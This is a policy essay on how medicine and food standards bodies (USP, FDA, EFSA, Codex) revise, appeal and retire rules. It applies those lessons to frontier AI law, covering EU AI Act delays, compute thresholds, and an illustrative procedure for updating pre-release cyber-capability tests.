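The compounders answered that shorter dates would cost more and make medicines harder to get. Pharmacies would have to make and test more batches, and patients who had to refill more often might miss doses. Wedgewood Pharmacy, an appellant that would have borne some of the cost, said in *USP Grants Compounding Pharmacies' Appeal of Revisions to Compounding Rules* (2020) that USP had no scientific evidence for the change. The American Hospital Association (AHA) had also raised concerns about implementation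 and compliance, and had urged USP to delay Chapter 797.

The table, which draws on Serumaga's *Revisions to USP Compounding Standards 〈795〉 and 〈797〉* (2022), shows what the argument changed between versions of Chapter 797. In a media-fill test, staff do a practice run with nutrient broth instead of the drug, so that any microbes they introduce will grow and become visible.

| Version | Beyond-use dates longer than the chapter's standard limits | Media-fill test for staff | Sampling the air for microbes |
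|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 official text | Allowed, on the basis of suitable information and experience | Once or twice a year, depending on risk | Every 6 months |
| 2015 draft | No provision | Every 3 months | Monthly |
| 2018 draft | Up to 90 days, with stability data | Every 6 months | Every 6 months |
| 2019 text, suspended | Not allowed | Every 6 months | Every 6 months |
| 2022 text, official from 2023 | Up to 180 days, under extra conditions | Every 6 months, or every 3 for long-dated preparations | Every 6 months, or monthly for long-dated preparations |

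The 2022 text is better designed than the 2019 text, which USP suspended. A pharmacy that wants longer dates can have them if it tests its staff and rooms more often, while other pharmacies avoid that expense. The panel had found no fault with the 2019 text, but sending it back led to this compromise. The drawback was that the looser 2008 rules stayed in force, though it is hard to tell whether this harmed patients. Prosecutors accused the company behind the 2012 outbreak of breaking the existing chapter, and a stricter one might not have prevented the outbreak.

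Compounders were still unhappy. APC (2022) had sent USP a 92-page comment on the 2021 drafts, asking for beyond-use dates of up to a year and no limit on batch size. The final text capped batches that need sterility testing at 250 units. It allowed 180 days only for preparations that a pharmacy sterilises in their final container and then freezes, and as few as 60 days for some others. In *U.S. Pharmacopeia <797> Regulatory Implementation* (Brunner and Cunningham, 2023), two APC officials called the cap arbitrary. As they read USP's published reasons, the committee wanted to test a larger share of each batch, since ten units are 4 per cent of 250 but only 2 per cent of 500.

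The compounders were right to doubt this reasoning. Suppose 2 per cent of the vials in a batch are contaminated. Ten vials drawn at random will include at least one bad vial between 18 and 19 per cent of the time, whether the batch contains 250 vials or 500. A better argument for the cap is that when the test misses a bad batch, fewer patients receive vials from it. Brunner and Cunningham countered that making more batches means more handling, and so more chances of contamination, but they gave no data on the size of that effect.

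APC gave notice of another appeal around the start of 2023, but the chapters still became official on schedule. In June it urged state pharmacy boards to reject the new limits on dates and batch size and keep the earlier requirements. Because state boards decide how far to enforce the chapters, opponents who fail to change a text at USP can still try to persuade individual states not to enforce it.

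### The 2026 appeal rules

Under USP's 2026 rules, an appeal no longer postpones a standard automatically. Anyone may appeal within 60 days of publication, and anyone who also wants a delay must request it separately within the same period. The chair of the Council of Experts consults the committee and decides within 30 days whether to grant the delay. A standard usually becomes official six months after publication, so companies know about halfway through that period whether the date will be postponed. The urgent revisions described earlier cannot be appealed or postponed.

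The appeal itself goes through up to three stages:

1. The chair assesses it within 30 days and may dismiss it, send the standard back to its authors or refer the appeal to the full Council.
2. The Council decides by majority vote. The appellant can insist on a hearing, which must take place within 60 days of the referral. Members of the committee that wrote the standard may take part in the discussion but not the vote.
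3. The appellant can ask for a final review by seven people: the president of the USP Convention, three Council members chosen by the chair and three trustees chosen by the chair of USP's board.

At each stage the reviewers mainly examine the process, such as whether the committee gave enough notice and time for comment. They may also consider factual issues that would justify reconsideration, but they "may not consider issues of scientific judgment". This limit keeps a panel with less expertise from overruling the committee on chemistry and stops companies from rearguing a scientific point after losing the ballot.

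Most of the compounders' complaint in 2019 concerned scientific judgement, so under these rules they would have had to present it differently. APC (2023), for example, called its new appeal "process-based" and objected that USP had failed to document the scientific basis for its limits. A reviewer would then have to decide whether missing reasons are a procedural fault or only a sign of weak science. The rules would be clearer if they required the committee to publish the evidence for each contested number, because a reviewer could check for publication without judging the evidence.

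The new rules save time but give the chair much more power. The chair makes the first assessment, has the final decision on a postponement, and selects three of the seven final reviewers. The Council and the final panel must work "with a sense of urgency" but have no deadline for deciding. An appellant who fails to get a postponement could therefore pay to comply with the text and then win the appeal months after it took effect.

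An AI standards body would have even more reason not to suspend rules automatically when they are appealed. The few frontier developers can all afford lawyers, and any of them would have reason to appeal a test it expected to fail. The unsuccessful challenge to Chapter 825 delayed it by at least nine months, longer than models took to reach a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. A new AI test should take effect on its scheduled date unless a reviewer who did not help write it finds a good reason to suspend it. The body could also write its rules in separable parts, so that a dispute over one threshold does not delay reporting or security duties that nobody has challenged.

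### Europe's postponed AI duties

An appeal stopped Chapter 797 after its text was ready, whereas the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were delayed because the technical standards were late. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices a year later. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. It entered into force only six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

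Late standards were a large part of the cause. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed on emergency measures, such as letting a draft skip its final vote if national bodies had already approved it at the previous stage. They aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026, which was still after companies would have had to comply.

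The drafters had some excuse, since they began work before Parliament and the Council had settled the text of the Act. They also could not simply copy existing international standards, because those mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

Without a harmonised standard, a company must defend its own method to a regulator, and providers of some biometric systems must also hire an outside assessor. Few assessors were available.

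The Commission's November 2025 proposal also cited two problems that the standards organisations had not caused. Guidance was late, and many member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act, although the deadline for doing so had passed in August.

The Commission also faced political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause covering the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused at first. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. In November the Commission proposed one, as part of a wider package to reduce the cost of digital regulation. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the package, arguing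 that it weakened protections people had been promised.

Some delay was hard to avoid without finished standards, but Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards organisations miss their deadline. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows the standards. This resembles the FDA's power to write a test when USP does not. Drafting the specifications would have taken the Commission time and staff, and it might not have finished much sooner than CEN and CENELEC. Still, postponing the duties instead was a political choice that late standards do not fully explain.

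### Should a duty wait for its standard?

The Commission first proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that adequate standards or other support existed, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made those deadlines the fixed start dates.

Waiting for the standard has advantages. A company that has to guess what "adequate" testing means may buy the wrong tools and then pay again when the standard appears. Large companies can absorb that cost, but a small firm selling hiring software may not be able to. Regulators in 27 countries may also guess differently from one another.

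But if a duty starts only when its standard is ready, the people writing the standard control when it starts. Many of them work for companies the law will regulate, and manufacturers have been accused of exploiting USP's comment rounds to keep rivals off the market. A fixed date removes the incentive to delay the standard, provided companies believe the date will hold. After one postponement six days before the deadline, some will reasonably count on a second. Companies that prepared on time for August 2026 have also spent money that their competitors saved.

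Delay also does more harm where there is no older rule to fall back on. When USP suspended the new Chapter 797, pharmacies still had to follow the 2008 version. The Act's high-risk duties had no earlier version, so until December 2027 only general laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, apply to most hiring software. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply.

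The EU instead let the duties on providers of general-purpose models begin on schedule, on 2 August 2025, although no harmonised standard existed. The Commission published a code of practice to fill the gap, but only on 10 July, more than two months after its deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission could not fine providers for breaking the duties until August 2026, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Providers that did not sign the code, such as Meta, could show compliance in another way.

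That approach would suit other frontier AI rules. A handful of wealthy developers that already run their own safety tests can manage an unfinished standard far better than thousands of small firms. Until the standard is ready, the law could require each developer to use a documented method of its own and explain it to the regulator. First-year penalties could apply only to developers that did no serious testing or hid the results. A developer that likes its own method would have little reason to help finish the common one, so the law should also set how soon after publication the standard replaces developers' own methods.

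Illinois will soon try a less careful version of this arrangement. If the profession has not agreed on a standard for frontier AI when yearly audits begin in 2028, auditors will have to choose their own methods, because the act does not let the state agency write a substitute standard or postpone the audits.

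## Re-examining and retiring old rules

Pharmacopoeia texts that go unrevised for years can contain tests that most chemists no longer use. Before USP's 2005 convention, about 800 of its monographs, nearly a fifth, needed updating, and about 2,000 more had not yet been written, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

Revisions tend to happen when a company wants one. USP changes a monograph when, for example, the FDA approves a second generic version of a medicine and its impurities differ from those in the first. If no company is seeking a new approval, the monograph can stay as it is for decades.

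USP asks companies for better tests, and the FDA has begun to revoke old food standards in batches. The EU is reassessing all its older food additives on a timetable, and Codex withdraws pesticide limits that nobody supports with new data.

### USP's modernisation programme

Many old monographs rely on thin-layer chromatography. A dissolved sample travels up a coated plate, and a chemist judges its impurities from the spots it leaves. Modern instruments separate and measure each impurity, so they can catch a tablet that would pass the old test.

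On 28 May 2010, USP announced a programme to replace such tests. According to Brendelberger's *Modernisation of USP Monographs*, it covered monographs that used obsolete technology, raised safety or environmental concerns, or lacked methods for essential matters such as impurities. USP listed them in a public spreadsheet and asked manufacturers to donate their own methods. In return, it offered certificates of appreciation, public recognition and progress reports (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2011).

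Companies sent fewer methods than USP expected. Most were unwilling to share them with competitors, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *USP Monograph Modernization Initiative*. A company that donated a method would have paid to validate it, and its rivals could then have used it for free. A certificate does little to change that. USP now develops a method in its own laboratory if no company submits one, though it still asks manufacturers for samples, the names of impurities and the limits the FDA has approved.

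Progress was slowest for excipients, the inactive ingredients that give a tablet its bulk or help it hold together. Pink Sheet's *USP Still Has a Long Way to Go in Updating Excipient Monographs* reported that USP had modernised only about 10 per cent of the excipient monographs the FDA considered high priority, with "minimal" input from industry. Talc was one of the FDA's concerns, because the existing test could miss asbestos fibres. It asked for a better test in 2010, and USP's expert panel published its recommendations in 2014.

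USP can also delete a monograph, which it calls an omission, and its 2026 rules let it delegate omissions to staff. Delegation makes sense for a medicine that nobody sells, since a committee has more useful work to do. But omitting the monograph for a medicine still on sale would remove the public test that section 351(b) of US drug law makes binding, leaving only the limits in each company's confidential application. Staff should therefore have to confirm that a product has left the market before they omit its monograph.

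### Clearing out US food standards

A US food standard of identity specifies what a product must contain to use a particular name. The FDA began issuing these standards in 1939, when some products sold as jam contained very little fruit, and has since established more than 250, according to its *Standards of Identity for Food*. Many read like recipes. Ingredient lists and nutrition labels, which came later, now serve much of the same purpose.

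By 1995 the FDA had acknowledged that its food standards needed modernising. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Targets 52 “Obsolete” Food Standards of Identity for Revocation* (2025) reports that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture proposed general principles in 2005 for deciding which standards to keep, reopened the proposal for comment in 2020, and then withdrew it. Meanwhile the FDA revoked a few standards one at a time. It revoked the one for French dressing in 2022 because shoppers expected tomato in the dressing and the standard did not require it.

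In July 2025 the FDA announced that it was revoking, or proposing to revoke, 52 standards in three groups:

- 11 for canned fruits and vegetables that US grocery shops no longer sold, which it revoked by a "direct final rule", a procedure that skips the proposal stage unless significant objections arrive
- 18 for dairy products, which it proposed to revoke after public comment
- 23 for other foods, such as macaroni, fruit juices and shellfish, also after public comment

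The first group of revocations took effect on 22 September 2025. According to the FDA's list, it included the standards for artificially sweetened canned figs and canned field corn. The FDA expected neither costs nor benefits, because no firm was making the products (*Revocation of Food Standards for 11 Products Not Currently Sold*, 2025).

The other 41 have taken longer. FDA's *Proposal to Revoke 18 Standards of Identity for Dairy Products* allowed 60 days for comment, and comments on both proposals closed in September 2025. In its *Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables* (2026), FDA promised an interim final rule and two final rules on outdated standards that year but did not name the foods. In spring 2026 the agency's website still described the 41 as proposals. Keller and Heckman's *2026 Regulatory Agenda Released* (2026), which summarises the government's July plans, lists new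 proposals to revoke standards for bakery products, frozen peas and more canned goods, but no final rule for the 41.

The FDA has moved more decisively where an industry wanted a change. In July 2026 it lowered the minimum for dissolved solids, mostly sugar, in pasteurised orange juice from 10.5 to 10 degrees Brix. The previous minimum was more than 60 years old, and the disease citrus greening had left many Florida oranges below it, according to Ripon Advance's *Cammack, Lee, Franklin commend new FDA rule updating orange juice standard* (2026). Members of Congress supported the growers.

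Even with support, a change can take decades. In 2005 the FDA proposed letting cheesemakers use milk concentrated by ultrafiltration, and the July 2026 agenda still listed the rule as unfinished.

A quicker method is to amend many standards together. In October 2026 the FDA allowed salt substitutes in foods whose standards had permitted or required only ordinary salt. Crawford (2026) explains in *FDA eases salt-substitute rules amid MAHA push for healthier foods* that the FDA amended 80 standards, and that the change reached 139 because 59 others refer to those. The rule still took three and a half years from proposal to publication, but 80 separate rules would have taken far longer. However, a drafting error would also affect all 139 standards.

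An old rule does more harm if it permits something dangerous than if it restricts a product nobody makes. US rules long allowed Orange B, a synthetic dye, on sausage casings. Its only manufacturer stopped making it after studies raised health questions, and the FDA last certified a batch in 1978. A consumer group petitioned for repeal in 2008. The FDA proposed repeal in September 2025, received 16 comments, 15 of them in favour, and issued the order in July 2026 (FDA, 2026). In the 48 years after the last certification, a company could have asked the FDA to certify a new batch under the old listing.

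The Trump administration's deregulation drive prompted both the Orange B order and the 52 revocations. A clean-up that depends on political interest may not happen again for a generation, and officials who want to report a large number of repeals will start with the easiest ones, such as the standard for canned figs.

### The EU's timetable for food additives

The EU set its timetable in law. A 2008 regulation required the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks for the EU, to reassess every food additive authorised before 20 January 2009, more than 300 in total. A 2010 regulation set deadlines of the end of 2015 for colours, 2018 for most other additives and 2020 for sweeteners.

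EFSA missed the final deadline. It published its opinion on saccharin in November 2024 and on acesulfame K in 2025, more than four years late, and still had other sweeteners to review. Many studies on old additives date from the 1970s and 1980s, and companies needed time to produce new ones.

The programme did reach additives with large commercial interests behind them, such as titanium dioxide, which whitened sweets, chewing gum and icing. EFSA found no clear cause for concern in 2016 but asked for more data, and in 2021 it concluded that it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned the additive from food in 2022. JECFA reviewed the evidence in 2023 and kept its more permissive position, so the ban is open to dispute. But without a schedule, EFSA would probably have taken much longer to re-examine the additive. Reassessment can also loosen a rule, as when EFSA raised the acceptable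 daily intake of saccharin from 5 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

The European Commission may remove an additive from the EU's approved list if nobody supplies the data EFSA needs. In 2018 it removed calcium sorbate, a preservative, because EFSA lacked studies on whether it could damage genes and no company offered to provide them. Calcium sorbate had too few buyers to justify paying for the studies, and the Commission had not found it harmful. Potassium sorbate, a close chemical relative with a much larger market, stayed approved.

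### Pesticide limits that expire

Codex routinely applies this rule to its limits on how much of a pesticide may remain in or on a food. A pesticide becomes a candidate for review 15 years after the expert panel on residues last fully assessed it. Manufacturers or governments must then supply current studies of its toxicity and of the residues that normal farming leaves. If nobody offers data, the pesticide committee can recommend withdrawing the limits.

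If the data are incomplete, a sponsor can promise to supply the rest, and Codex then keeps the existing limit for up to four years. It does not grant a second four-year period, which makes the extension much harder to abuse than an open-ended one.

Withdrawing a limit can close export markets, even though it does not ban the pesticide. A country without a limit of its own may apply a very low default, which in the EU is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. Pesticides whose patents have expired are the most likely to lose support, because the original maker earns little from them and competitors would share the benefit of any new study. Farmers of spices or tropical fruit in poorer countries often rely on these cheap products. The committee has therefore spent several years discussing what to do about old pesticides that raise no health concern but have no sponsor.

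The EU's pesticide reviews removed more than nine times as many active substances for lack of company support as after an adverse assessment. When the reviews began in 1993, about 1,000 substances were on sale in at least one member state. By the European Commission's 2009 count, 26 per cent had passed, about 7 per cent had failed on the evidence, and 67 per cent had been removed because companies submitted no dossier, submitted an incomplete one or withdrew it. Some companies probably withdrew because they expected to fail, so these figures do not show that the removed substances were safe.

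| Method | What starts a review | If nobody supplies evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USP modernisation | A request, or USP's own list | The old text stays | Outdated tests survive where no company gains from replacing them |
| FDA clean-up | A decision by officials | The old standard stays | Rules for vanished products go; disputed rules can wait for decades |
| EU additive programme | A deadline in law | The Commission may remove the additive | Disputed additives get a review, often late; some without sponsors disappear |
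| Codex periodic review | 15 years without a full assessment | Codex withdraws the limit, after up to four years' grace | Obsolete limits go, along with useful ones that no company will pay to defend |

Expiry removes outdated rules more reliably than any other method, but it also removes more useful ones. For pesticides and additives that loss may be acceptable, since each rule lets a company sell something and the company can pay to keep it. When a rule restricts companies, however, the firms with the money and data to keep it gain if it lapses.

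A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so a safety duty can lapse even when it has broad support. The US government's security programme for high-risk chemical plants, which covered about 3,200 sites and aimed to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals, expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate.

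### What a computing threshold measures

The computing thresholds in frontier AI laws, 10^25 training operations in the EU and 10^26 in the three US states, are certain to become outdated. The number of training operations is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the seconds of training. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10^26.

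Lawmakers chose this measure as a proxy for a model's ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" behind it, by which a model's errors fall at a fairly predictable rate as developers add computing power and data in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. Only rich companies can afford a run this large, so the threshold also spares small firms the duties.

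Over time, though, a fixed compute threshold catches more models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected the number of models added to grow each year. If regulators have to read documents on 200 models, they will have less time for the few that can do something new.

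The same line also misses more models that matter over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 2^3, or 1.25 × 10^25, in two years. Eight months later it would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's line.

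Gains made after pretraining widen the gap. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering, and the extra computation this takes for each question does not count as training. Caputo doubts that the EU's phrase "cumulative" training computation could cover such gains without considerable stretching. California's count also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Outside estimates put the training of its base model at around 3 × 10^24 operations, under a third of the EU threshold.

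Caputo also argued that pretraining might be reaching its limits because developers were running out of good text, while acknowledging that others disagreed. The case against a fixed threshold requires only that some progress come from sources other than pretraining, and by 2025 some clearly did.

A rule's wording can become outdated, as well as its threshold, and changing the threshold won't fix the wording. Caputo points out that the EU rules cover "models", although much of the risk may come from systems that combine a model with tools and let it act on its own.

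### Review, adjustment or expiry

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the three states' laws began as a temporary figure in the US executive order of October 2023, to be used until the Commerce Secretary defined something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The states kept the figure but not the plan to replace it.

Regular review is the only remedy that can change what a law measures, for instance by adding the computation a model uses to answer questions. It can also fail as the Orange B listing did, when the facts were plain for decades but nobody acted. California's yearly recommendations at least mean that the question is considered every year. The EU's duty to update "when necessary" would be stronger if the Commission had to publish a dated decision each year, with reasons, even when it left the number unchanged.

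A law can adjust its thresholds automatically, without a yearly vote. California's consumer privacy law, for example, raises its revenue threshold in line with inflation every two years. An AI law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That number is manageable, but one company's enormous run could release its competitors from their duties even though their models were no safer. Developers also often keep their compute totals secret, so a company might not know whether the law covered it. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish one threshold for the coming year.

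A formula for updating a threshold also has to specify whether the threshold rises or falls, which depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to monitor the few most advanced models should raise its threshold as training runs grow, while one meant to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon should lower it as training becomes more efficient. The legislature should choose the purpose, because that choice decides whom the law protects and from what. A single number cannot serve both purposes, so a law that has both needs a threshold that rises as training runs grow and a separate trigger for dangerous abilities, such as the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

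An expiry date would work poorly for the threshold itself. If the threshold lapsed, so would the definition of a covered model, and developers could escape every duty by persuading a legislature not to renew it. Expiry would suit exemptions much better. If the European Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, that exemption could end after a year unless the provider submits new evaluations, made with the tools and reasoning methods then available. The provider would have to pay for the evidence, as a pesticide maker does, and if it submitted none, the law would cover the model again.

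## Building an update procedure for one frontier AI requirement

A frontier AI law would have to combine these methods. The procedure below illustrates how, using a US federal duty to test each new frontier model, before release, for the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. No bill sets it out in this form, and Congress could choose different numbers of days. Federal policymakers are already concerned about the risk. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary cyber reviews of advanced models, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports. In July, after a hack involving OpenAI, a House bill proposed letting the government restrict or shut down risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

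### What Congress would decide

The statute would have four provisions that only Congress could change:

1. Before a covered developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must run the tests in an official annex and send the results to an agency in the Commerce Department.
2. The duty covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any other model that the agency designates with published reasons. An attack is serious if it could cause harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic.
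3. If a model reaches a trigger score in the annex, the developer may not release it until outside testers have spent a set number of hours trying to get past its safeguards and failed.
4. If the agency finds a test inadequate, it must notify the standards body that writes the annex. If the body does not publish a replacement draft within 30 days, the agency must write one.

A high score leads to extra duties instead of a ban because scores are not yet a measure of likely harm.

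The agency can designate smaller models because training keeps getting more efficient. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would by contrast let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its computation, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary mentions no power to lower them. Thresholds that can only rise suit a law about a few very large companies, but they are a poor fit for a law about a dangerous ability.

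The word "new" is also hard to define because, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, developers already update their models almost weekly. Requiring the full tests for every update would make testing endless, but requiring them only for a new product name would let a developer improve a released model step by step without testing it again. The FRONTIER Act leaves the criteria for a "substantial" modification to be set by regulation. In the illustration, the annex contains a short screening test for every update. The developer repeats the full tests if the screening score rises by more than its margin of error, and in any case every six months.

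Congress would also have to decide whether internal use counts as release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would require models to be tested before internal use or release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Testing before internal use would catch a dangerous model earlier, but developers would have to test more unfinished versions. The illustration covers only release to customers.

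### What the annex would contain

A private non-profit body would write the annex and the agency would adopt it. The first part would list the tests, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software or breaking into a simulated company network from start to finish. The second part would set the procedure, including the tools, the time allowed and the scoring. It would require the developer to test a version of the model without its trained refusals, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The third part would set the trigger scores.

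The trigger scores need revising because each trades off two kinds of error. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing the whole break-in on each attempt. If testers run it ten times, the chance that it fails every time is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, in which case the developer would report that it cannot do the task. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. The committee might therefore require 30 attempts and treat a single success as the trigger.

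But a much weaker model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would then reach the trigger 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^30), and its developer would have to pay for outside testers. Requiring two successes would cut that to about 4 per cent, but the test would miss the stronger model 18 per cent of the time. The right balance depends on what an attempt costs and how much harm a missed model could do. Both will change, so a statute should not fix the number of attempts or the number of successes required.

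### From a proposal to a binding test

Nine paid members vote on the annex. They serve fixed terms, and the body's board can remove them only for cause. Nobody who works for a covered developer or owns its shares can be a member, but developers' engineers sit on an advisory panel. A ballot is valid only if at least six members vote for or against, and a majority of those votes decides. A committee this small can meet at short notice, but it may include nobody who understands, say, the control systems of a power grid, and four absences would leave it unable to decide.

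Anyone proposing a change must supply a procedure that others can repeat, with results from at least three models. One of the models must be a reference standard, with a known cyber ability planted by its makers. The proposer must also estimate the test's error, describe how hard the testers tried to bring out each model's ability, and report how often the models appeared to recognise that they were being tested. Staff have 30 days to check all this and publish a draft. That is enough time for perhaps one outside laboratory to repeat the runs, so some faults will appear only after the test becomes binding.

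The public then has 30 days to comment on the method and a few sample questions, while the real questions stay secret. A month is enough for a developer with a policy department but short for a university group or a small charity. The committee revises the draft and votes within 15 days. If its edits make a test easier, it must allow another 14 days for comment and vote again within a week.

The agency has a further 15 days to adopt the text, rewrite it or send it back. To avoid a second comment round, the agency itself publishes the committee's draft and receives the same comments as the committee. Congress set up a similar arrangement for horse racing, where the Federal Trade Commission publishes the private authority's proposed rules for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject them. Officials can do little checking of their own in 15 days, so they will usually accept the committee's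 text. The Supreme Court has tolerated near-automatic approval, as long as the agency does decide. So if the agency misses its deadline, the old annex stays in force and anyone affected may ask a court to order a decision.

The agency could also come under political pressure. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent centre for AI standards had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The illustration therefore requires the agency to publish its reasons for each decision and a record of any White House contact about the draft.

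The new text becomes binding 30 days after publication. US administrative law normally requires at least that long, so Congress could save little time at this step. A developer whose model is nearly ready may have to repeat its tests and postpone a launch. It can avoid some of this by adopting the new test early.

The table compares the total with that of USP's ordinary route. USP sets no deadline for drafting or for considering comments, so the table uses the same assumption of three months for each.

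| Stage | Days in the illustration | Days at USP |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the proposal and drafting | 30 | about 91 (assumed) |
| Public comment | 30 | 90 |
| Revising the draft and voting | 15 | about 91 (assumed) |
| Agency decision | 15 | none |
| Waiting for the official date | 30 | about 183 |
| Total | 120 | about 455 |

The illustrative procedure takes about a quarter of USP's time. Most of the saving, 213 of the 335 days, comes from shortening the comment period, when outsiders can object, and the wait before the official date, when companies prepare. If a test lasted only eight months, as ARC-AGI-3 did on its easier set-up, it would still be in force for about four months. The committee would have to start work on its successor as soon as it took effect.

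The first annex would take longer, because the body would have to recruit its members first. The illustrated procedure allows 180 days for it, and until then each developer must use and document its own method. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary the same amount of time for the main regulations. A 2025 bill would have given the Energy Department only 90 days to start standardised evaluations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The illustrated procedure could revise a test four times in that period.

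### Emergencies, appeals and the yearly review

Suppose researchers show that a cheap new attack tool triples models' scores on the simulated network. The agency could publish a written finding and order every covered developer to repeat its tests with that tool. The order would lapse after 180 days. The ordinary procedure takes 120 days, so the committee would have time to make the change permanent, with two months to spare. The agency could renew the order once, after public comment. An order based on a few days' evidence may turn out to be wrong, for instance if the tool works on only one company's models.

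Each emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to one developer's model. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for 45 days and then a final one for 90, or 135 days in all, and could renew the final order only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. That rule would suit the illustration too. But the bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A law that combined the bill's design with the illustration's would have to say that an order about testing practices is still allowed.

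An appeal against a new test must arrive within 10 days of publication. Three reviewers who had no part in writing the test then have 20 days to rule, so they finish before it takes effect. They can consider whether the committee followed the procedure and published its evidence. The test starts on schedule unless they find a good reason to suspend it. The short deadlines favour companies with lawyers on call, and a developer may pay to comply with a test that a court later strikes down.

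Once a year the committee publishes a decision on every test, with reasons, even if it changes nothing. An annual decision would not have been enough for ARC-AGI-3, so the committee must also act when models from three developers score above 80 per cent on a test. It then has 30 days to publish a harder draft or explain why the current test still serves its purpose. Staff can replace leaked questions within 14 days without a vote if models score about the same on the new set. The committee cannot change the scope of the duty, which the agency reports on separately to Congress.

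### What carries over from medicines and food

| Feature | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in the statute, tests in a separate text | Yes | Tests go out of date much faster than duties |
| Data showing that a test works | Yes | Evaluators can measure repeatability and error now |
| Government writes the test if the standards body does not | With changes | Needs a fixed deadline, and staff who can already design tests |
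| Specialists vote, and those with a conflict abstain | With changes | Developers' employees would have a conflict on every ballot, so the committee must exclude them |
| Physical reference standard | With changes | A model with a known planted ability can play this part, but it will resemble the newest models less each year |
| Published tests | With changes | Developers may train on the questions, so only the method can be public |
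| 90-day comment period and six-month wait | With changes | Some tests would be obsolete before they took effect |
| Fast route for urgent changes | With changes | Rushed rules should lapse unless the committee confirms them |
| Limits lapse if nobody supplies data | With changes | Suits exemptions; developers would gain if a duty lapsed |
| Scientists estimate the danger, governments set the limit | With changes | The separation is useful, but evaluators cannot yet turn a score into a probability of harm |
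| A new private text binds without government approval | No | US courts would probably object to it for a new body |
| Unanimous adoption | No | One country could block a test that its own developer would fail |
| Safety factor of 100 | No | A test score is not a dose, so dividing it has no clear meaning |
| Seller may depart from the standard if the label says so | No | People who never used the model could be harmed |
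| Income from selling test materials | No | The body would have a reason to prefer its own tests to better free ones |

### Approval before release

The illustrated law lets a developer release a model without asking permission once it has done the tests. A drug company must wait for the FDA's approval, and several groups have studied whether AI developers should too. In its 2023 report *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended approval gates at which the developer would have to prove that its model was safe enough. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in 2024 that drug companies produce good safety evidence largely because the FDA controls entry to the market. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that regulators go further over time, perhaps first reviewing a developer's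 risk assessment before a large training run, then deciding on release after independent tests.

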